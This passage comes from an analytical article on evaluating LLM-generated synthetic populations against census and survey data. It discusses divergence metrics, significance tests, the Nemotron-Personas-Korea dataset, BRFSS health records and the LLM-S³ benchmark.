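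| | TVD | Wasserstein | KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) | KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.017 |
| Table B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| Table C | 0.20 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.324 | 0.108 |

### Small numbers and averages

Jensen–Shannon divergence stays close to zero until the gap between the generated and real proportions is quite large, because for modest errors it grows roughly with the square of the gap. If half of a population is female and a generated table is 60 percent female, the divergence is 0.007. If the table is 75 percent female, it is 0.049.

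*Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026) compares simulated people with the populations of Canada and the United States and treats values below 0.05 as "minimal distributional differences". The table with 75 percent women would meet that standard. The paper rates a value of 0.008 for sex in the United States as excellent agreement, but with base-2 logarithms that value corresponds to an error of about 10 percentage points.

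(It is possible that they are really reporting something else. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and in that case 0.008 would be an error of about one point. Natural logarithms would make the divergence 31 percent smaller than base 2 does. LLM-S³ has a score of its own with a further conversion. Figures from different papers are often not comparable for reasons like these.)

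Averaging over attributes can also hide a large error in the one a researcher wants to study. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, had two models generate health survey records for Colorado and Mississippi. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence over 14 attributes was 0.031, but it was 0.000 for sex and 0.129 for type of health insurance. A Jensen–Shannon divergence in base 2 is never larger than the TVD, so on average at least 13 percent of the records would need a different type of insurance, and the figure could be as high as 42 percent.

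Scores for single attributes also do not reflect errors in the joint distribution, whichever measure a researcher picks. The table with too few retired women has a distance of zero for sex alone and for employment alone, but its TVD across the six combinations of the two is 0.20.

### Why significance tests are little help

The usual statistical tool for comparing a table with a population is a significance test. It starts from the assumption that the rows are random draws from the real distribution and works out how surprising the observed gap would be. For the share of women, the test statistic is

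*z* = (*q* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the real share, *q* the generated share and *n* the number of rows. By convention, values beyond about 1.96 in either direction count as significant.

Suppose the real share of women is 52 percent and the generated share is 53. With 100 rows, *z* is 0.2 and the table passes. With 10,000 rows, *z* is 2.0 and it fails. With a million rows, *z* is 20. The error is one percentage point each time, which wouldn't matter for most purposes. A small table can pass with a much larger error. If 60 percent of 100 rows are women, the share is 8 points off, but *z* is only 1.6 and the table passes.

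*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) examines a dataset of one million fictional Koreans. The dataset's provincial population shares differed from the official figures by 0.06 percentage points on average, yet all 17 provinces had a *z* beyond 2.

A generated population almost certainly differs a little from the real one, and a significance test will nearly always detect the difference if there are enough rows. Researchers can usually generate as many rows as they like for a few dollars, so they can largely determine the test's result by choosing the number of rows. The test also assumes that rows are independent, but rows that a model writes in one batch are not.

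### One million fictional Koreans

Bae examined Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA released in April 2026. Each of its million records contains attributes such as sex, age, province, education and occupation, along with several written descriptions of the person. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), a tutorial for the dataset, calls every persona "demographically accurate".

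The demographic columns came from a probabilistic graphical model, not a language model. This is a statistical model that specifies how likely each value of an attribute is given the values of certain others, such as marital status given age. A program can then draw random records from it. The language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, wrote only the descriptions, so the dataset is not evidence about whether language models can reproduce proportions. But it has been measured unusually carefully, and the difficulties of measuring it would arise with a table from any source.

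*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) divides the records into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces. It compares the share of records in each cell with the share in Korea's April 2026 resident register, which lists 44.0 million people aged 19 and over. The total variation distance (TVD) was 0.0005 for sex alone, 0.0055 for province alone, 0.0159 for age group alone and 0.0181 across all 204 cells.

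Song and Hong use TVD because it limits how far any subgroup's share of the dataset can differ from its share of the register. For any subgroup built from the 204 cells, such as all men under 40 in Seoul and Busan, the difference is at most 1.81 percentage points. The group made up of every cell with too many records reaches that limit, but most gaps are much smaller. The largest error in a single cell was 0.15 points, for women aged 70 and over in Seoul.

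The limit is measured in percentage points of the whole population, so it gives less assurance about small groups. A dataset could leave out a group that makes up 1 percent of the country and still be within the limit.

For comparison, Song and Hong calculate that a random poll of about 2,900 people has a margin of error of 1.81 points. Polling more people would reduce that margin, but generating more records with the same wrong proportions would not reduce the gap.

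A yes-or-no survey result could be off by at most 1.81 points if the fictional people in each cell answered exactly as the real people in that cell do. Song and Hong state this assumption but did not test it. If the answers within cells are wrong, the error can be far larger.

### Two yardsticks for the distance

A distance of 0.0181 is hard to interpret without knowing what good and bad results look like. Song and Hong constructed one example of each.

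The bad result was a population made by multiplying the official marginal distributions together. It has exactly the right shares of each sex, age group and province but no association among them, so every province has the same age structure. Its distance from the official joint distribution was 0.0520.

As a benchmark for a good result, they estimated the distance that chance alone would produce if the method were perfect. They drew a million records at random from the official joint distribution, measured the sample's distance from it, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average distance was 0.0051, and 95 percent of the distances fell between 0.0045 and 0.0057.

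The dataset's distance of 0.0181 is about 3.5 times the sampling noise, so chance doesn't explain it. Comparing it with the 0.0520 for the population without associations is less straightforward, because that population has perfect marginals, while the dataset's distance also includes errors in its marginals. To make the comparison fair, Song and Hong raked the dataset to the register's three marginals, which reduced the distance to 0.0073, about a seventh of 0.0520. The dataset therefore preserves most of the association among the three attributes.

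The adjustment was small, with weights between 0.913 and 1.093. Song and Hong also tried weighting each of the 204 cells directly to its official share. This makes the distance zero by construction, so the zero is not evidence that any other column is accurate.

Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so in a table of 2,000 rows it would produce a distance of about 0.11 on the same 204 cells. A perfect random sample of 2,000 Koreans would therefore have a larger distance than a million records with no association among the attributes. Most tables written by language models have a few thousand rows at most, so their raw distances mean little without an estimate of how much is noise.

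The measured distance also depends on the number of cells. When Song and Hong used five-year age groups (544 cells), the distance from the April 2026 register rose from 0.0181 to 0.0265. With single years of age (2,754 cells), it was 0.0421. Errors that cancel out within a broad group become visible in narrow ones, and cells with fewer records are also noisier.

### The same records against a different count

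Song and Hong then held the dataset fixed and varied the official statistic, using 19 months of the register and two years of the census.

| Official count of adults | Distance (TVD) |
|---|---|
| Register, April 2026 | 0.0181 |
| Register, January 2025 | 0.0075 |
| Census, Korean nationals, 2024 | 0.0056 |
| Census, nationals and foreign residents, 2024 | 0.0142 |
| Census, Korean nationals, 2025 | 0.0139 |

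The dataset matches the 2024 census of Korean nationals about as closely as a random draw of a million people would. It is more than three times as far from the April 2026 register as from the census. The equivalent poll sizes are about 30,000 people for the census and 2,900 for the register.

Some of this is due to the passage of time. Korea is aging quickly, and between January 2025 and April 2026 the register changed by 0.0160, more than twice the dataset's distance from the January 2025 figures. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17 percent of the dataset, compared with 15.20 percent of the January 2025 register and 16.30 percent of the April 2026 register. Almost all of the gap between the dataset and the later register is therefore due to the date. A researcher who compared the dataset only with the later register might conclude that it underrepresents old people and look for a bias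 in the model that generated it.

The rest comes from differences in who is counted. The register records people at their official address, includes Koreans living abroad and leaves out foreigners. The census counts people where they usually live, and its total includes 1.9 million adult foreign residents. At the same point in late 2024, the census of nationals and the census total were 0.0131 apart, more than twice the distance between the dataset and the nearer of the two.

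Which of these counts is right depends on the purpose. For a simulated election poll, it is the register, because Korean pollsters weight to it. For traffic or electricity demand, the census total seems better because it includes foreign residents, who also travel and use electricity.

A dataset's makers could normally settle the question by naming the population they were aiming at, but the tutorial gives the source of the population data only as government statistics released between 2020 and 2026. The card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, a larger version of the dataset, lists dates for its health and food sources but no table or date for the population figures. Of the candidates Song and Hong tried, the 2024 census of nationals matches the dataset most closely and so makes it look most representative. They do not claim it was the source, and another candidate might be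 a better match.

So a distance means little without the date and population definition of the reference distribution. Raking reduces the dependence on the date. After Song and Hong raked the dataset to each month of the register in turn, the distances ranged from 0.0067 to 0.0094, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0222 before raking. Researchers still have to choose which population to target.

If researchers take the supplied proportions from a survey file and then score zero-context and context-enhanced tables against the same file, the comparison can favor the context-enhanced table, because only its prompt includes information about the file's peculiarities. The RECS file, for example, has far too many Alaskans before weighting, so a zero-context table that matched the United States perfectly would lose points for having a smaller share of Alaskans than the file.

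### Easy and hard combinations

Sex, age and province are an easy test because they are weakly linked. The population with no association among them was only 0.0520 from the truth, so even a program that drew the three attributes separately would put every subgroup's share within about 5 percentage points of its true value. Other attributes are much more closely linked, and Bae found large errors for some of them in the same Korean dataset.

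Women hold about 40 percent of the management jobs in the dataset and 19 percent in official statistics. Among plant and machine operators, the figures are 29 and 10 percent. Only 4 percent of the dataset's engineering graduates work in plant and machine jobs, compared with 18 percent in a government survey of graduates. Military service is compulsory for Korean men, and by Bae's estimate, 26 to 29 percent of men aged 19 to 22 are serving at any time. In the dataset, 1.1 percent of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty, a smaller share than among men in their early thirties.

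NVIDIA's card partly explains the errors in occupation. According to the card, sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently in the model, with no allowance for their combined effects. Some other combinations of attributes are more accurate. The marital status of men and women is within 3 points of the official figures, and first names fit the year of birth, with old-fashioned names concentrated among older people.

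Bae's figures for occupations depend on sorting 2,120 job titles into nine official classes, and some titles could go in more than one. With the original sorting, the link between sex and occupation was 58 percent as strong in the dataset as in official statistics, below Bae's 70 percent threshold for a pass. With a revised sorting it was 71 to 73 percent, just enough to pass. The excess of women in management hardly changed.

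Bae also tested whether the dataset supports the right conclusions, by training a simple statistical model on the synthetic records to predict occupation from sex, age and education. On synthetic records it had not seen, the model's predicted distribution of occupations almost exactly matched the actual one, with a TVD of 0.001. On 816 employed people in a real 2025 survey, the TVD was 0.159.

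## How close do models get when no proportions are supplied?

NVIDIA built its Korean dataset from official statistics, but in zero-context generation a model has to rely on what it learned in training. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), which introduced LLM-S³, assumes that models can reconstruct plausible distributions from this knowledge alone.

A model's training data includes published figures, such as the share of Americans over 65, and a much larger amount of ordinary writing about what retired people, renters or Mississippians are like. The model can recall a figure it has learned, but otherwise it has to estimate. Zero-context generation should therefore work best for widely published facts about large places, and less well for small places, questions never used in a survey, and anything that has changed since the training data ended.

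### Where recall runs out

Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked three GPT models for the 2020 populations of Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, and areas within it. All three gave the county's exact population every time, but for its census tracts, neighborhoods of about 4,000 people, at most 3 of each model's roughly 890 answers matched the official count.

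The tract answers were still reasonable estimates, with the best model's typically off by a factor of about 1.2. But the models pulled their estimates for small areas toward a typical size. In a smaller test on block groups, the areas that make up a tract, a tenfold difference in real population became about a fourfold difference in one model's answers and a 2.2-fold difference in another's. Some tracts contain only one block group, so both names refer to the same place. The models gave these places populations 17 to 29 percent lower when the prompt called them block groups, which wouldn't happen with a recalled figure.

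These models are from 2026, so the problem isn't limited to old ones. A model inventing the residents of a small county would probably also make them resemble the residents of a typical county, although Shah and colleagues asked only for totals and median incomes.

Recall also varies by country. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, repeating each question for the United States, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. In English, the three strongest models got 66 to 79 percent right for the US and UK. No model got more than 31 percent right for Nigeria in any of the five languages tested. On a larger set of questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 96 percent on culture and 98 percent on politics but 26 percent on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect this is because the statistics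 are mostly in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mainly on running text. A model might therefore generate believable individual Nigerians but get the proportions of the population wrong.

There is less evidence about recent change. A model can't recall figures published after its training, and Song and Hong found that Korea's population shares moved noticeably in 15 months. But older figures aren't necessarily easier. The eight models were right 9.2 percent of the time about Nigeria's 2006 census and 8.6 percent of the time about its 2024 health survey. (Only three questions drew on that census, so this is a weak comparison.)

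A representative survey population must also combine attributes realistically. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models on this using ten public datasets about Americans. One question, for example, asks for the probability that a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. A score of 0 is no better than treating every answer as equally likely, and a score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the real one. Asked directly for probabilities, the best open models averaged 41 on questions with one background attribute and 33 on questions with two to five.

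The models did best on arrests, college degrees, occupations and census data. For three of these four, the exact tables behind the questions are on government websites, which is consistent with the models partly recalling the answers. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs of memorization and found none, since models did no better on questions whose wording seemed familiar to them. But a model could learn a table of occupations by sex without training on a benchmark question about it, so I consider that check weak evidence against recall.

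They also used 63 of the harder tasks to score a simple rule that gives every group the correct overall share. If 10 percent of adults have diabetes, the rule estimates 10 percent for people of every age and weight. It scored 46, and no model, including GPT-4.1, did meaningfully better. The correct national figure alone was therefore about as useful on these tasks as all the information the models had about the outcome and how it varied between groups.

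### A health survey for two states

Anderson and colleagues also used GPT-4.1, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate whole survey records. Both models are from 2025. The records were for the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone health survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each model wrote 6,220 records for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi, matching the real sample sizes.

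The prompt was to generate records representative of the state's adults in 2023. It listed 14 variables and their answer codes but included no example records, target shares or other figures. It also instructed the models to use any information they had about BRFSS, or any other source, to make the marginal and joint distributions realistic.

Anderson and colleagues tried batches of 50 to 200 records. Larger batches sometimes broke off early or had formatting errors, so they settled on 75 records per call, which took about 83 calls for Colorado and 41 for Mississippi. The models had to follow a fixed output format, and a program then checked every value against the survey's list of valid codes. It dropped any record with an invalid code, because correcting the value would have meant guessing the answer.

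The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real, weighted survey for most of the attributes.

| Attribute | Colorado, Gemini | Colorado, GPT | Mississippi, Gemini | Mississippi, GPT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Exercise | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Age | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
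| General health | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Education | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Race | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Smoking | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.093 | 0.043 |
| Income | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.102 | 0.045 |
| Heart disease | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Diabetes | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| Insurance | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.129 |
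| All 14 attributes | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.031 |

A random sample of 3,044 people would usually have a divergence below 0.001 on attributes like these, so chance explains very little of the larger figures.

The result for sex is weak evidence of knowledge about either state, because a model could match it by making half the people women. The result for exercise is better evidence. If 80 percent of adults exercise, an even split would have a divergence of 0.073, far above any of the four results.

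For uncommon conditions, the errors are larger than they look from these divergences. Suppose 8 percent of adults have heart disease, recorded as yes or no. A synthetic table in which nobody had it would have a divergence of 0.041. About 34 percent would need to have it for the divergence to reach 0.078, Gemini's figure for Mississippi.

Insurance was the least accurate attribute in all four tables. Gemini put too many people on employers' plans, and GPT-4.1 put too many on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, especially in Mississippi. Both generated far too few uninsured people, and GPT-4.1 generated none. Batch size can't explain this, since even a 5 percent share would be nearly four people in every 75.

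Colorado's real respondents have more education, higher incomes, lower BMI and better health than Mississippi's, and they exercise more. The populations that both models generated generally differed in the same directions, though Colorado's were slightly too healthy.

BRFSS is a well-known public survey, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that some of its structure is probably in the models' training data. This makes it a favorable test for recall. The results might be worse for a survey absent from their training data.

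### From records to neighborhoods

Anderson and colleagues then used the records to build complete adult populations, with 4.4 million people in Colorado and 2.2 million in Mississippi. For each census tract, they raked the records to match official totals for age, race, sex, income and education, then copied each record according to its weight. Each copy kept the original record's health attributes. They did the same with the real BRFSS records for comparison.

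| Source of the records | Mean divergence of the records | Mean divergence after raking |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, GPT | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Colorado, Gemini | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Mississippi, Gemini | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Mississippi, GPT | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| Real survey, each state | – | 0.007 |

Raking helped most where the records were worst, and afterwards the populations from the two models were about equally good. But raking only reweights records, so it can't produce uninsured people if there are none in the original records.

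The populations from the real survey look about three times as accurate, but the comparison favors them because they are made from BRFSS records and BRFSS is also the reference distribution. If the survey had reached too many healthy people, these populations would reproduce that error and still score well. Anderson and colleagues warn against treating them as a fully independent benchmark. The real-survey populations' average divergence of 0.007 comes almost entirely from education, flu vaccination and income, while their divergence for insurance, diabetes and heart disease was at most 0.002.

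The study also compared its tract estimates of insurance coverage with the American Community Survey, a more independent check because it doesn't compare the real survey records with themselves. The real records clearly did better than the models' records. In Colorado, the correlation between estimated and official coverage across tracts was 0.59 for the real records, 0.22 for Gemini's and −0.08 for GPT-4.1's. In Mississippi, the figures were 0.48, 0.26 and 0.03.

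The models did much better at reproducing which tracts have more people in poor health. Correlations with CDC estimates were between 0.74 and 0.87 for the generated records, compared with 0.83 for the real ones in both states. The CDC bases its estimates on BRFSS, so this comparison may favor the real records too. The tracts' demographic make-up comes from official totals, so the high correlations suggest that the models assign poor health to roughly the right kinds of people. Still, the generated populations mostly had too few people in poor health.

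A good marginal distribution can be misleading, as the BMI results show. GPT-4.1's records for Mississippi had a BMI divergence of 0.008, which rose to 0.048 after raking. The same procedure left the real survey records at 0.000, so raking alone doesn't explain the increase. More likely, GPT-4.1's records had both the wrong mix of incomes and the wrong link between BMI and people's backgrounds, and these errors partly cancelled until raking corrected the incomes.

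### Other generated populations

Older models had similar strengths and weaknesses. In the 30 samples that Zhou and colleagues generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, 49.9 percent of people were women, compared with 50.9 percent in the census, and the average age was about right. But 38 percent lived in rural areas, compared with 20 percent in reality, and too many people had a degree. In one sample 21 percent were Black, compared with 12 percent in the census. The samples also had too few people at the extremes of income, though it's hard to say by how much, because the benchmark shares listed for income add up to only 78.5 percent.

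When asked directly what share of Americans were Black, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered between 12.1 and 12.4 percent in all ten attempts. But it didn't follow that figure when writing rows, so a wrong share in a table doesn't prove that the model can't recall the right one.

The rows were also too regular. In a test of ten batches, the share of women was the same in every batch. Ten independent random samples would almost never agree so exactly, so the model was probably splitting each batch by a fixed quota. Zhou and colleagues instead take the agreement as a sign that the batches are independent.

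A larger audit compared 10,138 personas from ten models with US census benchmarks. The generated populations were far from the census figures on age, education and income, and most models reused a small set of popular names. Generating the personas incrementally brought the variety of names in some models close to that of the real population, but more varied names don't make the ages or incomes correct.

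Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave models much less information. They took 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and had five models imagine the person behind each set, including the person's age, gender, race, religion and location. GPT-4o had produced the answers while playing young people, 79 percent of them women, with an average age of about 19.

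| Model | Women (%) | Men (%) | Non-binary (%) | White (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 45 | 29 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 9 | 3 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 78 | 0 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The imagined people had an average age of around 30 and mostly lived in large American cities. No model's population was more than 1 percent Black, and none included any Muslim or Jewish people. The results changed little when Amidei and colleagues repeated the process ten times, so more runs would not have corrected these imbalances.

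This exercise has no census benchmark, and the models were asked to imagine individuals, not to represent a country. But it shows that when each person is a separate task, a model that gives the most typical answer every time can produce 826 men in a row. Anderson and colleagues asked for a representative population in batches of 75, and their models got the sex ratio almost exactly right. Some of that accuracy therefore probably comes from the form of the request.

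The models also inferred identity from personality in ways that look like stereotypes. When the researchers changed the answers to maximize psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior, the non-binary share rose from 29 to 89 percent for GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 percent for Claude. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that supports a link between psychoticism and non-binary identity.

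### Which attributes models recover

When asked for a representative population of a large, well-documented place, models can reproduce the distributions of sex, age, exercise and flu vaccination fairly well without being given proportions. General health, education and race were also reasonably close in the BRFSS tables, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had done badly on education and race.

Insurance, diabetes and heart disease were much less accurate. Anderson and colleagues note that the difficult attributes tend to have many categories or uncommon ones. Accuracy for income and smoking depended heavily on the model and the state. GPT-4.1's divergence for income was 0.014 in Colorado and 0.102 in Mississippi.

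How often a figure is published doesn't fully explain the pattern. Diabetes rates are widely published, yet the rates in all four tables were far from the real ones. The models may have learned the correct rates but not reproduced them in the tables, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and race. A researcher could test this by asking for the diabetes rate directly and comparing the answer with the table.

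Models also seem better at reproducing differences between groups than exact levels. They correctly made Colorado healthier than Mississippi. They also put poor health in roughly the right neighborhoods, but mostly understated how common it was. A health department could perhaps use such a population to choose which neighborhoods to survey first, but using it to estimate how many patients a new clinic would have is risky.

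## Does adding proportions bring the output closer to the real survey?

In the benchmark that directly compared prompts with and without proportions, adding proportions improved the match with the real survey in 13 of 16 cases, usually by a small amount. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* presents this benchmark, which scores four models on each of four datasets. A higher score means a closer match. Two of the four models are small Llama models with 8 billion parameters each.

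| Data source | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.6490 → 0.6569 | 0.6490 → 0.6862 | 0.6508 → 0.6571 | 0.6520 → 0.6726 |
| Trell video app | 0.3170 → 0.3410 | 0.3320 → 0.3617 | 0.2353 → 0.2557 | 0.2992 → 0.2792 |
| Young People Survey | 0.6674 → 0.6764 | 0.7008 → 0.7210 | 0.6567 → 0.6569 | 0.6549 → 0.6539 |
| Household energy (RECS) | 0.6334 → 0.6092 | 0.6384 → 0.6403 | 0.5597 → 0.5883 | 0.3826 → 0.5529 |

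Adding proportions lowered the score in three cases: GPT-3.5 Turbo on RECS, and Llama 3.1 on the Trell data and the Young People Survey. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.0 improved on all four datasets, though Llama 3.0's gain on the Young People Survey was only 0.0002.

The mean change over the 16 cases is 0.021, but it drops to 0.011 without Llama 3.1's score on RECS, which rose by 0.17. No other score moved by as much as 0.04.

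Adding proportions improved GPT-4 Turbo's scores more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's on every dataset, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4 Turbo makes better use of context. But choosing the better model sometimes helped more than supplying proportions. On RECS and the Young People Survey, GPT-4 Turbo without proportions scored higher than any of the other three models did with them.

### What a change in the score means

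The score is a converted Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each target attribute, Zhao and colleagues calculate *D*, the divergence KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) of the generated distribution *Q* from the real distribution *P*. They then convert it in two steps:

*L* = ln(1 + 1/*D*)

*S* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

The score *S* approaches 1 as the divergence shrinks to zero and approaches 0 as it grows. A dataset's score is the average of *S* over its target attributes.

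A score of 0.65 does not mean that the output is 65 percent correct. Even a perfect random sample would score below 1, because it would differ slightly from the population by chance. For a question with three answers and a sample of 2,000 people, the divergence would typically be about 0.0005, which gives a score of about 0.88.

Converting the score *S* back to the divergence *D* shows how large the gains are. The two steps are *L* = *S*/(1 − *S*) and *D* = 1/(e^*L* − 1). On the General Social Survey's question about environmental spending, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.6495 to 0.7005. The first score gives *L* = 1.853 and *D* = 0.186, and the second gives *L* = 2.339 and *D* = 0.107. The 8 percent rise in the score therefore corresponds to a 43 percent fall in divergence.

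If a table leaves out one answer completely and has all the others in the right proportions, its divergence, using natural logarithms, is −ln(1 − *s*), where *s* is the real share of the missing answer. A divergence of 0.186 corresponds to leaving out an answer that 17 percent of people give, and 0.107 to leaving out one that 10 percent give. GPT-4 Turbo's tables may not have had this particular fault, but their errors were of about this size. The gain on this question is real, but the result is still far from a random sample.

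Here are some other results converted in the same way.

| Target attribute | Model | Divergence without proportions | Divergence with proportions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the environment | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.186 | 0.107 | −43% |
| Spending on health | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.182 | 0.113 | −38% |
| Spending on big cities | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.193 | 0.164 | −15% |
| Household electricity use | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.229 | 0.222 | −3% |
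| Household electricity use | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.242 | 0.293 | +21% |
| Household electricity use | Llama 3.1 | 1.214 | 0.541 | −55% |
| Total energy cost | Llama 3.1 | 1.117 | 0.300 | −73% |

The percentages that Zhao and colleagues print beside their scores can overstate or understate an improvement. They give Llama 3.1 a 44.5 percent improvement on RECS and GPT-4 Turbo a 5.7 percent improvement on the General Social Survey. The first looks about eight times as large, but the actual reductions in divergence are much closer in size. Even after improving, Llama 3.1 was more than twice as far from the real distribution of electricity use as GPT-4 Turbo was with no proportions at all.

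The benchmark uses KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), and in this direction the divergence stays finite when the generated table has nobody in a category, so a model that never produces an uncommon answer loses only some of the points. This is convenient for scoring small tables, but it also means the benchmark penalizes too little variety, a common fault in generated populations, fairly lightly.

Comparisons between datasets are less reliable than comparisons between modes. Electricity use is numeric, so calculating a divergence requires sorting the values into bands, and the result depends on the number of bands. The low scores on the Trell data may partly reflect choices like this one.

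### Losses inside the averages

A dataset's average score can rise while the scores for some of its attributes fall. For the datasets other than the Young People Survey, Zhao and colleagues give separate scores for 32 combinations of model and target attribute. Supplying proportions raised the score in 22 and lowered it in 10.

The clearest example is GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Trell data, where the average rose by 7.6 percent.

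| Target attribute | Without proportions | With proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Content views | 0.2992 | 0.4160 |
| Videos watched per weekend day | 0.2848 | 0.2797 |
| Videos watched per weekday | 0.3669 | 0.3272 |

Two of the three attributes got worse. The divergence for weekday viewing grew by 25 percent, but the large gain on content views outweighed it in the dataset's average. Among the other four models, content views improved for three, while the two measures of daily viewing improved in only three of eight cases. The average is therefore little help to a researcher who wants to know how much people watch on weekdays.

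Adding proportions also made some results worse on the General Social Survey, but by smaller amounts. Llama 3.0 did better on the environment and health but worse on big cities, where its score fell from 0.6596 to 0.6430. GPT-3.5 Turbo got slightly worse on the environment.

The detailed figures for the Young People Survey can't be used. The table of separate scores has the same values for both modes, apart from one that differs by 0.0001. For all four models, these values average to the published score for context-enhanced generation. Most likely somebody copied the context-enhanced figures into the zero-context columns by mistake. In that case the summary scores could still be correct, but readers can't check them or see which film genres improved. If the detailed table is right, the proportions had no effect on this dataset. Excluding this dataset leaves 10 improvements in 12 cases, which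 is much the same result.

Zhao and colleagues scored each target attribute in the benchmark separately, including electricity use and total energy cost. A table in which the heaviest users of electricity had the smallest energy bills could therefore score just as well as a sensible one. So the experiment doesn't test whether proportions improve the joint distribution, even though full attribute simulation is by definition meant to approximate it.

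### Would better demographics have helped with energy use?

RECS was the only dataset whose supplied proportions were all demographic, and for three of the four models they made little difference or made the output worse. Another part of the same benchmark, partial attribute simulation, suggests a reason. There, the models predicted electricity use for real households from prompts that included each householder's sex, age, employment, state, education and other details. Those prompts gave far more information than a list of marginal distributions, including which attributes occur together.

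| Score for electricity use | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real profiles | 0.6554 | 0.5648 | 0.3114 | 0.2669 |
| Whole table, no proportions | 0.6208 | 0.6267 | 0.5484 | 0.3753 |
| Whole table, with proportions | 0.5976 | 0.6302 | 0.5763 | 0.5113 |

Three of the four models produced a worse distribution of electricity use when given real household profiles than when given none. They therefore seem to have been bad at estimating how much electricity a given household uses, and the wrong mix of households was probably not their main problem. Supplying demographic proportions would not correct those estimates.

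The tasks differ in more than the information supplied, so the comparison is imperfect. A model that answers for one household at a time may give nearly everyone a typical figure, whereas a model writing 20 rows together has its earlier rows in context and can avoid repeating them. On the Trell data, real profiles did help all four models with content views. Those profiles included other measures of each person's app use, which are much more closely related to viewing than age or sex is to electricity use.

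### Missing rows

Zhao and colleagues found many of the outputs unusable because the model either returned fewer rows than the prompt requested or wrote prose instead of a table. The Llama models failed 15 to 58 percent of the time. The GPT models almost never failed on the General Social Survey and Trell data, but failed moderately often on the more complex datasets. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the GPT models' larger size and more extensive training to follow instructions.

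The benchmark treats failed outputs as lost samples and scores the remaining rows. The smaller sample by itself adds little to the divergence. If 58 percent of 2,000 rows failed, random sampling would add about 0.005 to the divergence for an attribute with ten bands, compared with 0.002 for the full sample. Both figures are very small compared with the divergences in the benchmark, even if rows from the same batch resemble each other and so carry less information than independent rows.

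The bigger risk is that the missing rows differ from the others. The RECS prompt lists states alphabetically, so a model that worked down the list and stopped early would include California and Florida but might never reach New York or Texas. Only the context-enhanced prompt contains this list, so stopping early could distort the two modes differently. The output has no column for state, so nobody can check whether this happened.

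The modes could also have different failure rates. Suppose a model returns usable tables half the time without proportions and 80 percent of the time with them. A researcher would probably prefer the second prompt for that reason alone, but a score based only on the usable rows doesn't reflect this difference. If the failures are not random, the scores for the two modes are also based on different selections of the model's output. A fair comparison needs each mode's failure rate and a score calculated after researchers replace the failed outputs.

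This matters most for the largest gain in the benchmark, which came from Llama 3.1, one of the models that often failed. Without proportions, Llama 3.1 scored 0.3826, far below the 0.5597 of Llama 3.0, an earlier model of the same size. With proportions, their scores were close. The proportions may have corrected a specific mistake Llama 3.1 was making, or its run without them may have been unusually bad.

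More recent methods avoid most of these failures. Anderson and colleagues, for example, enforced a fixed output format and kept calling the model until they had enough valid records. This solves the shortage of rows, but if some kinds of record were more likely to fail than others, the resulting bias would remain.

### One run for each condition

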